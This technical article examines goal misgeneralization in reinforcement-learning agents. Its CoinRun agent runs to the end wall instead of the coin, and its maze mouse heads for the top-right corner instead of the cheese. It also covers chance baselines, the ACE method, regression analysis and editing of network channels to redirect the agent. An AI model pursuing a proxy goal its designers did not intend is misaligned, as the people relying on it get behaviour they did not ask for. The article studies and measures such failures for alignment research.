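| What the agent pursues | Coin moved to the middle | End wall made passable | Level mirrored, with the start on the right |
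|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes left to the coin |
| The end wall | Runs on to the wall | Stops at the wall or returns to it | Goes left to the wall |
| Movement to the right | Runs on to the wall | Goes through and continues | Stays at the right-hand end |
| Movement away from the start | Runs on to the wall | Goes through and continues | Goes left |

"Move right" is a simpler description than "move away from the start", but both fit the results equally well because they make the same predictions for both changes the team tried. A mirrored level would distinguish them, but it would also reverse the look of every wall and platform. An agent might fail to move left just because the level looked unfamiliar, so the tester would have to check that it could still handle mirrored obstacles.

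### What the critic responded to

The critic is a second source of evidence, because it outputs a number for any picture researchers give it. The coin is the only reward in CoinRun, so this number estimates how likely the agent is to reach the coin, discounted for the time it will take.

Langosco and colleagues measured the critic's output on 950 images. The images came from the beginning, middle and end of levels and from beyond the end wall, with and without a coin in view. The average output was much higher at the end of the level than at the beginning or in the middle. Having a coin in view made no discernible difference at any stage.

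A high estimate at the end would be correct in training, where the coin was close by and most of the hazards were behind the agent. The images without a coin are better evidence, because a critic that tracked the coin should give a lower estimate when the end of the level is empty. It should also respond strongly to a coin near the start. With the team's discount of 0.999 per step, a coin 5 steps away is worth 9.95 points and one 300 steps away is worth 7.4, even before allowing for the risk of dying on the way. The coin's appearance in the picture should therefore have raised the estimate considerably, but it did not.

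"No discernible difference" means that any effect was too small to show up against the variation between images. The network may still have detected coins. In the agent from *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues found one feature that responded to coins and others that responded to left-facing walls. They also found that the critic's estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

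That observation seems to conflict with the 950 images, but it comes from a different agent, trained for longer on the original version of the game. The yellow-brown shape was also next to a wall. In training, the coin always appeared beside the end wall, so a network could learn to respond to a coin and wall together and hardly react to a coin elsewhere. The AI Safety Camp team found some support for this when they examined the same agent in levels with moved coins. The coin had seemed to raise the critic's estimate in ordinary levels, but in these levels it generally did not, and features that had responded to coins now responded to other things as well. The team called these results somewhat inconclusive.

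### Why did the actor and the critic learn different proxies?

In a typical episode with a passable wall, the critic's value estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The agent then walked through the wall, away from the position with the highest estimate. The critic had learned a proxy based on location, while the actor had learned one based on direction. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

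This may seem odd, since the actor learns from the critic. The calculation that connects them makes it less surprising. In its simplest form, the training signal for a step from situation s to situation s′ is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward for the step, V is the critic's estimate and γ is the discount. A positive δ makes the action more probable. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the estimate is 9.00 where the agent stands, 9.05 one step to the right and 8.95 one step to the left. Neither step earns a reward. Moving right gives 0.999 × 9.05 − 9.00, or about +0.04, and moving left gives about −0.06. The algorithm makes moving right more probable.

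In training, moving right was the correct action almost everywhere in the level, apart from detours around hazards, so the actor could output "right" nearly every time. It never had to learn where to stop, because the episode ended as soon as the agent touched the coin. The critic's estimate had to rise towards the end of the level, so the critic had to learn visible signs of how near the end was, and the wall was a good one.

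The critic's estimate falls beyond the passable wall. If the agent had still been learning, a step from 9.90 down to 9.50 would have given a δ of about −0.41, and the algorithm would have begun to make the agent less likely to go through. But learning had finished before the test, and the actor does not use the critic's estimate to choose its moves.

Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference to the actor and the critic having different inductive biases. An inductive bias is a tendency to learn one solution rather than another that fits the training data equally well. They also warn that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one. Anyone who inspected only the CoinRun agent's critic would have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall and wrongly predicted that it would stop there.

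### What the attribution maps add

The comparison of images shows that something about the end of a level raised the critic's estimate, but not which part of the picture was responsible. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made attribution maps. For each pixel xᵢ, they calculated the gradient

∂V/∂xᵢ

which measures how much the critic's estimate V would change if that pixel changed slightly. They averaged the result over the colour channels, scaled it by the largest value in the picture and blurred it a little, so that whole objects would stand out rather than single pixels.

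The end wall received strong attribution in both training and test levels, and the coin, enemies and saws occasionally did too. This suggests that the critic used the wall to recognise the end of the level, which fits the peak just before the passable wall.

The maps are weaker evidence than either the passable wall or the 950 images. The researchers found the signs of the attributions hard to interpret, because a deadly saw sometimes appeared to raise the critic's estimate, so they looked only at the attributions' size. They concluded that the wall mattered more than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat. Gradient-based maps are also limited in general, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, while removing a coin is a large change to many pixels at once. If the critic's response to an object has already reached its maximum, slightly changing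 the object's colour makes no difference, although removing the object would.

An attribution map is therefore best treated as a suggestion about what to manipulate next. In *Understanding RL Vision*, for example, the researchers found a feature that seemed to detect saws and edited the network's weights to suppress it. The agent then died on a saw in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while its other failures hardly changed, so the feature clearly mattered. But when the researchers left the network unedited and made the saws invisible, the agent died on a saw in 32.2% of levels, so the edited agent must still have had some other way of detecting them. Similar edits to the features for walls and coins could test whether the actor uses either.

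### Direction or location in the maze?

Langosco and colleagues classify the top right corner of the maze as a location proxy. The mouse cannot simply be moving up or right, because the only route to the corner often runs partly left or down.

The mouse could still have learned to go as far up and to the right as the maze allows, rather than to reach the corner itself. In an ordinary maze, both rules lead to the same square. The team reported the passable-wall test only for CoinRun, but opening the corner and adding passages above it and to its right would provide a similar test for the mouse. A mouse with a location proxy should stop at the old corner, while one with a directional proxy should continue into the new passages.

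"The corner" could also mean either the corner of the maze or the corner of the picture. A tester could draw a small maze in the lower left of the picture, so that the maze's top right corner lies near the middle. If the mouse still went to that corner, it would be using the layout of the maze rather than a position in the picture. If it got lost, the tester would learn little, because the unusual picture might have disrupted its ability to find its way.

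## How much of the score is chance?

An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level passes most of the places where a tester might have put the coin, so it will often touch the coin without pursuing it. Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent with the coin at the right-hand end and tested it on 50,000 new levels with the coin in random places. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. An agent that ignores coins might have done as well, so the score alone doesn't show that this agent had partly learned to pursue them. To interpret the score, a tester needs a chance baseline, which is how often an agent that ignores the coin would reach it anyway.

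### Random moves or an invisible coin

Armstrong and colleagues' baseline was a policy that chose at random at each step between moving right, jumping to the right and moving down to the right. It collected 55.50% of the coins, only 3.63 percentage points less than the trained agent.

This policy differs from acting at random, although Kahn (2023) described it that way in a Fortune magazine article about the experiment. An agent that chose randomly among all the game's moves would step left as often as right and seldom get far from the start. It would collect few coins, so any agent that could run would seem to pursue coins by comparison.

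Even the rightward policy is too weak a baseline, because it ignores the saws, enemies and chasms as well as the coin. It should therefore die before reaching the coin more often than a trained agent, which lowers its score. A trained agent could be just as indifferent to coins and still collect more of them because it survives long enough to reach them. The gap of 3.63 points therefore doesn't separate interest in the coin from skill at staying alive, and Armstrong and colleagues think that skill may account for all of it. When they watched the standard agent, it ran past coins, and in one level it jumped against the end wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

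Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would touch a coin it can't see. If the same trained agent plays the levels with visible and invisible coins, its skill is the same in both cases, so any difference in its score must come from its response to seeing the coin.

The comparison could be made very precise, although nobody seems to have done so. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the Procgen games are deterministic, so the same moves in the same level always have the same results. A tester could run an agent through one level twice, once with the coin visible and once with it invisible, using the same random numbers to choose its moves both times. The two runs would be identical until seeing the coin changed one of the agent's moves.

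Cobbe and colleagues trained a third kind of baseline, a policy with its observations blanked out, which scored about 5 out of 10. It can't see hazards either, so its score also reflects both indifference to the coin and lack of skill. That score comes from levels with the coin at the far end. Moving the coin changes how many hazards lie in front of it and whether it is on the agent's usual path, so a tester who moves it has to measure the chance score again.

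### Correcting the scores for chance

Armstrong and colleagues built the test to try out ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), a method meant to help an agent work out which goal its training rewards stood for. The ACE agent collected 71.70% of the coins, and a "prudent" version collected 65.42%.

Suppose an agent goes for the coin, and always gets it, in a fraction q of the levels, and behaves like the baseline policy in the rest. Its score is then

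observed = q + (1 − q) × chance

Solving for q gives the chance-corrected rate:

q = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

For the standard agent, this is (59.13 − 55.50) / (100 − 55.50), or about 8%. The prudent version gets 22% and the ACE agent 36%. Cobbe and colleagues use a normalised score of the same form to compare results across the Procgen games.

The formula counts any advantage over the baseline as pursuit, even if it comes from better survival, so the 8% is not the share of levels in which the standard agent pursued the coin. The table shows how much the corrected rates depend on the choice of baseline.

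| Assumed chance rate | Standard agent | Prudent version | ACE agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, from the policy that saw nothing | 18% | 31% | 43% |
| 55.50%, from random rightward moves | 8% | 22% | 36% |
| 59.13%, if the standard agent ignores coins completely | 0% | 15% | 31% |

The last row best fits what Armstrong and colleagues saw. If the standard agent collects coins only by accident, its score is the chance rate for an agent of its skill.

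The paper's headline comparison is much more sensitive to the assumed chance rate than the corrected rates are. The paper describes the ACE agent's lead over the baseline, 16.20 points, as more than four times the standard agent's 3.63. That ratio would be about twelve if the chance rate were 58%, and less than two and a half if it were 50%. It is unstable because it divides by the standard agent's small lead, which may be entirely due to skill. The 12.57-point gap between the two agents doesn't depend on a baseline.

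The formula also assumes, too optimistically, that an agent pursuing the coin would get it in every level. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of Procgen levels can be solved, but their estimate is for coins in the usual place, and some levels may be impossible. Even a capable agent can die on the way to the coin. A better ceiling is the score of an agent trained with coins in random places. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, used such an agent as an expert from which a standard CoinRun agent could request an action.

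Even the expert left some coins that it could have reached. Trinh and colleagues trained a controller to decide at each step whether to follow the standard agent or the expert, and the pair collected more coins than the expert did alone. The expert's score is therefore a realistic standard of competence rather than a maximum. If the ceiling were 90%, an invented figure, the corrected rates for the standard, prudent and ACE agents would rise from 8%, 22% and 36% to 11%, 29% and 47%. A lower ceiling raises all three rates but leaves the ratios between them unchanged.

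Sampling error is a much smaller problem. For a success rate p measured on n levels, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.5913 × 0.4087 / 50,000) ≈ 0.0022

or about 0.2 percentage points. If the baseline policy played as many levels, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 0.3 points, and the gap of 3.63 is nearly twelve times that. The trained agent really did collect more coins than the rightward policy. What remains in doubt is whether the rightward policy shows what a skilled but indifferent agent would collect, and another million levels would not settle that. Nor would they show how much the score varies between training seeds, since Armstrong and colleagues give a single score for each kind of agent.

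Trinh and colleagues' experiment shows how a stronger baseline can change a conclusion. They tried five rules that made the standard agent ask for help when it was uncertain about its next move, and all five improved its score. But asking for help at random moments improved the score significantly more.

### How ACE used one bit of feedback

ACE belongs to Aligned AI, a company in Oxford that Armstrong co-founded. In CoinRun, the procedure had five steps.

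1. The agent trained on ordinary levels, which supplied examples of situations with and without a reward. Each example contained the last two pictures of the game and a grey bar that encoded the agent's action.
2. The agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, going mainly right, and saved the pictures from its first 50 steps in each. It received no rewards there.
3. ACE compared the new pictures with the old examples and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
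4. A person looked at two pictures, one that each candidate scored highly, and chose the one that showed the intended goal. A choice between two options is one bit of information.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function in place of real rewards.

The prudent version pursued the average of the two candidate rewards, without a human choosing between them. Its lower score is to be expected, since it was also still trying to reach the end of the level. Touching the coin ends a CoinRun episode, so an agent rewarded equally for both goals may do best to go to the end first and then come back for the coin. That route would count as a success in the 65.42% score, just as a direct run to the coin would.

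The ACE agent's behaviour on one level is clearer evidence that it pursues the coin than its average score is. Both the ACE agent and the standard agent jumped over the coin. The standard agent then stayed at the wall, but the ACE agent went back for the coin, which an agent that only moves right would not do.

The comparison between the two agents is not quite fair, because only the ACE agent had practised on levels with moved coins. It may have become better at turning back or landing on awkward ledges, whatever goal it was pursuing. A useful control would give the standard agent the same 100,000 extra steps with a reward for reaching the right-hand end. Still, 100,000 steps is only 0.05% of the standard agent's 200 million training steps. A much higher score after so little practice suggests that fetching many of the moved coins was within the agent's abilities. Shah and colleagues require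 this before calling a failure goal misgeneralization.

ACE was proprietary when Armstrong and colleagues published these results, so outsiders could not check how it arrived at its two candidates. The founders of Aligned AI, the company that developed ACE, were among the people testing it. Kahn reported that the company had just raised $730,000 from investors and had applied for a patent.

Part of the method has since become public. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, describe a version for classifying images and text. It trains two classifiers that must both fit the labelled examples. From a set of new, unlabelled examples, it selects the k on which the first classifier is most likely to answer no and the second yes, and adds this penalty, averaged over those examples:

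−log(1 − p₁(x)) − log p₂(x)

Here p₁(x) and p₂(x) are the probabilities of "yes" that the two classifiers give for example x. A matching term covers disagreement in the other direction. Reducing the penalty makes the classifiers disagree more confidently on the new examples where they already disagree most, without pushing them to disagree on the others. To determine k, the user has to supply a minimum for how often the two concepts differ in the new data.

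In CoinRun, one classifier could learn to answer yes to an end wall without a coin, and the other to a coin without an end wall. But Daniels and colleagues warn that disagreement alone doesn't always lead to the intended concept, because the classifiers can also disagree about an unrelated feature. The person in step 4 would then have to choose between two pictures, neither of which represented "get the coin". The 2025 paper explains the method better, but it isn't an independent check of the 71.70%, because it doesn't return to CoinRun and Aligned AI partly funded it.

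### Fewer misses than an indifferent agent

Puzzlingly, Langosco and colleagues found that even agents trained only with the coin at the end showed goal misgeneralization less often than the invisible-coin baseline predicted. These agents ran past the coin to the end less often than an agent that could not see it should have.

The agents may have had a weak attraction to coins. In training, the coin was always visible just before the reward, so an agent might have learned to steer towards one at close range while otherwise heading right. Alternatively, the coin might affect the agent's movements without attracting it. An unfamiliar object in the middle of a level could change the timing of jumps, and some of those jumps would hit the coin by chance.

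The gap could also come from how the researchers counted. They recorded goal misgeneralization only when an agent missed the coin and reached the end. Suppose that in 100 levels an indifferent agent touches the coin in 55, reaches the end without it in 30, and dies or gets stuck in 15. Its misgeneralization rate is 30%. If the baseline is the share of levels in which the agent does not touch an invisible coin, it is 45% for the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues describe the baseline only as the rate at which the agent would capture an invisible coin, so it is unclear how they counted levels in which the agent died or got stuck.

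Other evidence suggests that any attraction was small. In DeepMind's replication, making the coin invisible hardly changed the scores of agents trained with a fixed coin, and the critic in Langosco and colleagues' own agent did not respond noticeably to coins. Trinh and colleagues compared two versions of their controller. The first received the game's picture and called on the expert in 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the features that the standard agent's network computed from the picture, and called on the expert in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without. It tended to call on the expert near ledges, where many of the moved coins lay.

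Trinh and colleagues conclude that the standard agent's features do not capture the coin at all. That is a little too strong, since the features may contain a faint trace of the coin that the second controller never learned to use because relying on ledges worked well enough. But if the agent had strongly pursued coins, its features should have made them easy to find.

### Recording where the agent goes first

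Two agents can each collect the coin in 59 levels out of 100 and behave differently in the other 41. An agent that reaches the end of the level in 38 of those and dies in 3 is probably ignoring the coin, while one that reaches the end in 6 and dies in 35 may be pursuing the coin and failing. A tester can tell them apart by recording whether the agent first collects the coin, reaches the end or dies in each episode.

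| Outcome | What happens in CoinRun | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Object first | The agent touches the coin before it reaches the end | Pursuit of the coin, if this happens more often than with an invisible coin |
| Training place first | The agent reaches the end before it touches the coin | Pursuit of the end, or of movement to the right |
| Neither, death | A hazard kills the agent before it reaches either | Usually a capability failure |
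| Neither, timeout | The agent gets stuck or wanders until time runs out | Usually a capability failure, unless the coin was within easy reach |

The order in which the agent reaches the coin and the training place matters because behaviour after the first arrival is harder to interpret. In Trinh and colleagues' experiment, the standard agent was most often uncertain about its next move after it had reached the right-hand wall. If it then wanders back and bumps into the coin, a score based on the whole episode counts this as a success, even though the agent went to the training place first. For a robot, the equivalent is to record which object it grasps first.

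The exception for timeouts comes from a level in which Armstrong and colleagues put the coin in front of some monsters. The standard agent stayed on the left until time ran out, while the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin before the monsters got near. The monsters kept the standard agent from reaching the end of the level, but it didn't need to get past them to reach the coin.

The tester should report these outcomes separately for distinguishing placements, because the agent will collect a coin on its usual path whichever goal it is pursuing. To sort the levels, the tester can make the coin invisible and run the trained agent through each level, say, 20 times. If the agent touches the invisible coin nearly every time, reaching a visible coin there is little evidence about its goal. If it never does, the chance rate for that level is low, and going to a visible coin there is much stronger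 evidence that it is pursuing the coin.

Sorting levels this way will favour those with coins on high ledges, so the tester should first check that an agent trained with random placements can reach the coins. The tester also needs new runs to measure the chance rate in the selected levels, because an agent that touches the coin in 10% of runs still has about a 12% chance of missing it 20 times in a row.

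## Can an agent be drawn to both the object and its old place?

Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse with the cheese always in the top right corner, and it later ignored cheese placed elsewhere. They also trained fourteen other mice, each with the cheese at a random spot in a larger square region around that corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the mouse whose region was 5 by 5 squares in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, this mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

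If the cheese is always on the corner square, the mouse can earn every reward by going to the corner. If the cheese is placed within a larger region of 25 squares, about 15 of them open, a mouse that stopped at the corner would often miss it. The mouse has to learn to head for the top right and then find the cheese there. These two habits rarely conflict in training, but they do when the cheese is far from the corner.

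### One choice in each maze

The mouse starts in the bottom left, and a Procgen maze has only one route between any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the corner are therefore the same until they split at a single square, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. Before that square, a mouse pursuing the cheese makes the same moves as one pursuing the corner. After taking one branch, a mouse has to walk back to reach the other destination, so it can't pick up the cheese on its way to the corner. If the cheese lies on the route to the corner, the maze has no decision square.

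The team ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in the training region. That left 5,239 distinguishing placements, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A mouse that walked straight to the corner and stayed there would have reached none, so luck explains little of this score.

The score records whether the mouse reached the cheese, not which branch it took first, so the other 28.6% of mazes include some where it reached neither the cheese nor the corner. The mouse also picks each move at random, using the probabilities its network gives, so it has more chances to go wrong on a long walk than on a short one.

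### When does the mouse go to the cheese?

Two very different mice could score 71.4%. One takes the cheese branch about seven times in ten, whatever the maze looks like. The other nearly always goes to the cheese in some kinds of maze and seldom does in others. To find out which description fits better, Mini and colleagues tried to predict the outcome from the layout with a logistic regression:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃))

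Here x₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square, x₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and x₃ is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The team fitted the coefficients b on 80% of the mazes and predicted the outcome in the rest, repeating this for ten random splits.

Predictions from the three distances were right in 82.4% of mazes on average, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "reaches cheese", so the distances removed more than a third of the errors. They would have removed none if the mouse had ignored the layout. All three coefficients were negative, so the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger.

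The distance from the cheese to the corner was the best single predictor. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), the forum post that first reported the work, gives an example. In one maze, the mouse detoured four squares to pick up cheese on its way to the top right. In another, where the cheese was farther from the corner, it would not detour two squares.

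The team had chosen this network to test shard theory, a proposal that training gives an agent many separate influences on its behaviour, called shards. Each shard is most active in situations like those where it led to reward. On this reading, the mouse has a cheese shard and a corner shard, and the cheese shard is strong when the cheese is close to the mouse and near the top right, as it was in training.

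A simpler account is that the mouse attaches one fixed value to the cheese and another to the corner, and discounts both for the time it takes to reach them. The number of steps would then affect its behaviour, but the straight-line distances should not. In *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, Peli Grietzer (2023) counts the effect of straight-line distance as evidence for shards, though he allows that a more complicated single goal might still fit. For example, the mouse might place a small value on each turn spent near the corner and a fixed value on the cheese, without having learned that the cheese ends the episode. The regression shows that the pull of the cheese depends on context, but not which of these mechanisms is responsible.

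### Can the regression separate distances that rise together?

The first version of the analysis used four distances and correctly predicted 83.3% of outcomes, against a baseline of 69.1% in that sample. The fourth distance, from the decision square to the corner, had a puzzling coefficient. The mouse seemed more likely to go for the cheese when this distance was longer, but the sign reversed when the team used this distance alone. One reader suggested that a long walk to the corner might make the cheese the easier option. Another, Dan Braun, warned that the sign of a coefficient can be misleading when predictors are correlated.

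The difficulty is that few mazes have a long walk to the cheese but a short straight-line distance, or the reverse. With so few mazes to separate them, a regression can credit either distance with an effect that belongs to the other. The correlation between these two distances is 0.886. Statisticians measure the problem with the variance inflation factor, which for one predictor is

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

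where R² is the share of that predictor's variation that the other predictors account for. With R² = 0.886² ≈ 0.785, the factor is about 4.65, which makes the standard error of each coefficient about 2.2 times as large as it would be without the correlation. A common warning level is 4. The distance from the cheese to the corner has a factor of only 1.05, so the problem hardly affects it.

The team replied with a longer analysis, in which six of eleven measures of distance and position beat the baseline when used alone. It then put all six into one regression and repeated it on 2,000 random splits of the mazes. Only the three distances in the final model kept the sign they had when used alone. The fourth distance from the first version was not among the six, and the team concluded that its odd coefficient was an artefact.

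These checks are not fully independent, because the 2,000 splits all reuse the same mazes. A second batch of 10,000 runs was a better test. In that batch, leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese did not reduce accuracy. The results for the mice trained with other regions, from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15, also give reason to doubt that this distance matters.

| Distance | Accuracy when used alone | Accuracy of the other two without it | Sign of its coefficient in 13 mice |
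|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line | 77.3% | 75.9% | Negative in all 13 |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 75.4% | 81.9% | Negative in all 13 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% | 81.7% | Negative in 9, zero in 3, positive in 1 |

Leaving out one of the last two distances worsens the result by less than a percentage point, because either can replace the other. We can therefore tell little from the regression alone about which of them matters.

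Mini and colleagues got better evidence by editing mazes by hand. When they lengthened the walk from the decision square to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the mouse became reliably less likely to take its first step towards the cheese. Because this test looks only at the first step, the extra chances to go wrong on a long walk can't explain the result. Changing the straight-line distance on its own was harder, and the results were mixed. They still conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the mouse's pursuit of it, which is a stronger claim than these results support. The evidence is stronger for the effects of the walking distance and of the cheese's distance from the corner.

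### Does the pattern depend on a narrow training region?

A commenter on Grietzer's post argued that the training setup caused this mixture of goals. The commenter expected that if some of the training cheese had also been in the bottom right, the mouse would nearly always find the cheese, rather than acquire a third habit of visiting the bottom right. The commenter also suggested keeping the number of cheese positions at 25 but scattering them over the whole maze, and thought that DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, had an even chance of producing a mouse that found the cheese more than 90% of the time.

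One of the researchers answered that mice trained with the cheese in other regions behaved similarly, and that even the 15 by 15 mouse sometimes went to the corner. A teammate had retrained networks of the same design and seen similar behaviour. Lack of capacity was an unlikely cause, because a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer had also learned to get the cheese every time in training. The researcher agreed that scattering the cheese during training might well produce a mouse that pursued it everywhere, but nobody in the discussion ran that experiment.

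The objection limits how far the result generalizes, but it doesn't undermine the result for this mouse. Randomised-placement tests are by definition run on agents trained with the object in a restricted place, so testers should expect such mixtures. The mixture also depends on the size of the training region. The mice trained with 1 by 1 and 2 by 2 regions did not pursue cheese outside the top right at all, while the 15 by 15 mouse rarely missed it.

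### Finding the cheese inside the network

If the mouse is drawn to the cheese, some part of the network should represent the cheese's position and affect the mouse's moves. Mini and colleagues looked for such a part in three steps.

1. They looked for parts of the network that follow the cheese. The network converts each picture into a stack of small grids of numbers, called channels. About halfway through, it has 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 numbers in all. In channel 55, the positive numbers appeared where the cheese was and moved when the cheese moved. The team picked out eleven such channels by eye.
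2. They replaced the numbers in these eleven channels with those the network had produced for a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, this should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. In a test on 200 mazes, the likeliest move at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40% when it was elsewhere.
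3. They changed a single number. Setting one position in channel 55 to +5.5 often made the mouse walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese.

The 11% suggests that the channels carry some information besides the position of the cheese, perhaps about nearby walls. A new cheese position need not change the move at the decision square, which may explain why the 40% isn't higher. The new position may be on the same branch as the old one, or in a part of the maze where the mouse would ignore real cheese.

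A control experiment gave weaker support. The team measured the average change in the mouse's move probabilities across all open squares in 30 mazes. Replacing the eleven channels produced a change of 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26% when its place was random. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese was in a different place, but the difference was small. This average may understate their importance, because most squares lie in corridors where the mouse has no real choice.

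The intervention on a single number is stronger evidence than finding the channels, because a network can contain information that it does not use. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on the activations of language model agents could locate the goal to within two squares, even on a 15 by 15 grid. This shows that the agents' networks contain a rough map, but showing that the map affects their moves requires an intervention.

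One reader asked whether channel 55 was related to motivation at all, since it might only encode where the cheese is. Moving a person's dinner, for example, changes where they walk but not what they want. The team replied that several channels track the cheese but seem to affect the mouse under different conditions, so they may be inputs to different cheese-seeking processes. Editing channel 55 can't show whether it encodes a belief or a goal, because the mouse would head to the new spot if either one changed.

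The team also found that they could alter the two pulls separately. They recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and subtracted the difference throughout the run. Across 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese. They calculated a second difference by opening a path to the extreme top right of a maze, and adding it made the mouse more likely to head for that corner. Using both adjustments together produced both effects. Adding the cheese difference did little to strengthen the pull of the cheese, and subtracting the corner difference did little to weaken the pull of the corner. Subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so again the adjustment may have changed either what the network detects or what it pursues.

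### Where redirection failed

The team could redirect the mouse most reliably to targets near the route from the start to the top right corner, and less reliably to targets farther from it. One of the researchers guessed that editing all eleven channels would succeed about 50% of the time for targets in the top left and 14% for those in the bottom right, though nobody had measured these rates. When the team replaced the eleven channels' values with those from a maze whose cheese was in the bottom right, the mouse usually still went to the top right.

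These failures resemble the mouse's tendency to ignore real cheese that is far from the corner. We would expect this if the edit acts like moving the cheese, because the mouse is still drawn to the corner and a distant target has to compete with that pull.

To compare methods of redirecting the mouse, Mini and colleagues calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move on the direct route to a target. In 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These are probabilities per step and don't measure how often the mouse reached the target. At 0.647 per step, it would complete a ten-step route without a mistake only about 1% of the time, although it could still arrive after a few wrong turns.

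Putting real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the team did not find. The team also did not work out how the later layers turn the cheese's position into a move. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, criticises several earlier studies, including the team's, for finding what a network represents without analysing the algorithm it has learned.

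### A signal that points to the cheese only in training

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) provides part of the missing explanation. It examined the last convolutional layer of the same network, where high activity in channel 121 made the mouse go up. The study looked at decision squares where this activity was high, using 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the training region and 1,000 with it elsewhere.

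When the cheese was in the training region, up led to the cheese in 99.5% of cases, and the mouse went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95% of cases, but up led to the cheese in only 39%. In the rest, up led to the corner. A channel for moving right behaved almost identically. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because decision squares in the first set of mazes are usually closer to both destinations.

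The study tested whether channel 121 was a cause of the mouse's behaviour by setting it to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom right corner. This raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The edited mouse succeeded in 157 mazes where the original had failed, and failed in 35 where the original had succeeded. The result shows that a signal which was reliable in training can lead the mouse away from the cheese in the test. It doesn't show that the edit would help in mazes generally, because going up is rarely useful when the cheese is at the bottom.

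The study hypothesises that many such components each push for a particular move, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and that the final layers add up these pushes. This is close to the shard-theory account. The study's explanation for why the corner still attracts the mouse at all, which it calls a wild guess, is that the mouse first learned to go to the corner, then gradually learned to go to the cheese, and training stopped adjusting the network once the mouse got every reward.

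Recent work makes this guess more plausible. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach one object in a maze and then retrained them on another. The agents still preferred features of the first object, even when the second object did not share them. The mouse's reward never changed in this way, so the two cases are only loosely similar. Testing saved copies of the mouse's network from different stages of training would be more direct.

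Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested another possibility, that the corner is a stopping point on the way to the cheese. They used a maze network from the same original experiments. With the cheese in the bottom left, the network responded to it only faintly and moved right with a probability of 69%. When they started the mouse in the top right corner, the probability that it would turn towards the cheese was below 10%. If the corner were a stopping point, the mouse should have headed for the cheese from there. Each result comes from a single maze that the researchers picked, however, so the results don't show how common the behaviour is.

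### Mapping the results by position

Monte M, commenting on the original post, used 10,000 mazes with decision squares to plot how often the mouse found the cheese against the cheese's horizontal and vertical distance from the corner. The mouse always succeeded when the cheese was in the training region, and its success rate fell nonlinearly the farther away the cheese was.

The average of about 70% doesn't show this pattern, and it also depends on which mazes are in the test. Only a large maze has room for cheese far from the corner, so adding small mazes would raise the average without any change in the mouse. With the cheese in the bottom right, the same mouse succeeded 40% of the time in 15 by 15 mazes and hardly ever in 25 by 25 mazes.

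A tester should therefore report results by position, using mazes of one size so that the effect of distance from the corner is not confused with the effect of maze size. Testers can also use the same kind of map to compare agents trained by different methods. Each part of the map needs enough runs. The smallest group in Monte M's plot had 35 mazes, which gives a standard error of up to 8 percentage points. Dividing a 25 by 25 maze into 25 patches and running 100 mazes for each would reduce that to at most 5 points and take 2,500 runs, about half as many as Mini and colleagues analysed.

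## What does the agent choose when two objects are placed at random?

The mice in the corner experiments could rely on position. If the rewarded object appears in a random place in every training level, the agent must find it by appearance, but it can still learn something the designers did not intend. The object's colour and shape always occur together in training, just as the coin and the end wall did in CoinRun. To find out which the agent follows, a tester can place two new objects at random, one with the old colour and one with the old shape, and record which the agent reaches first.

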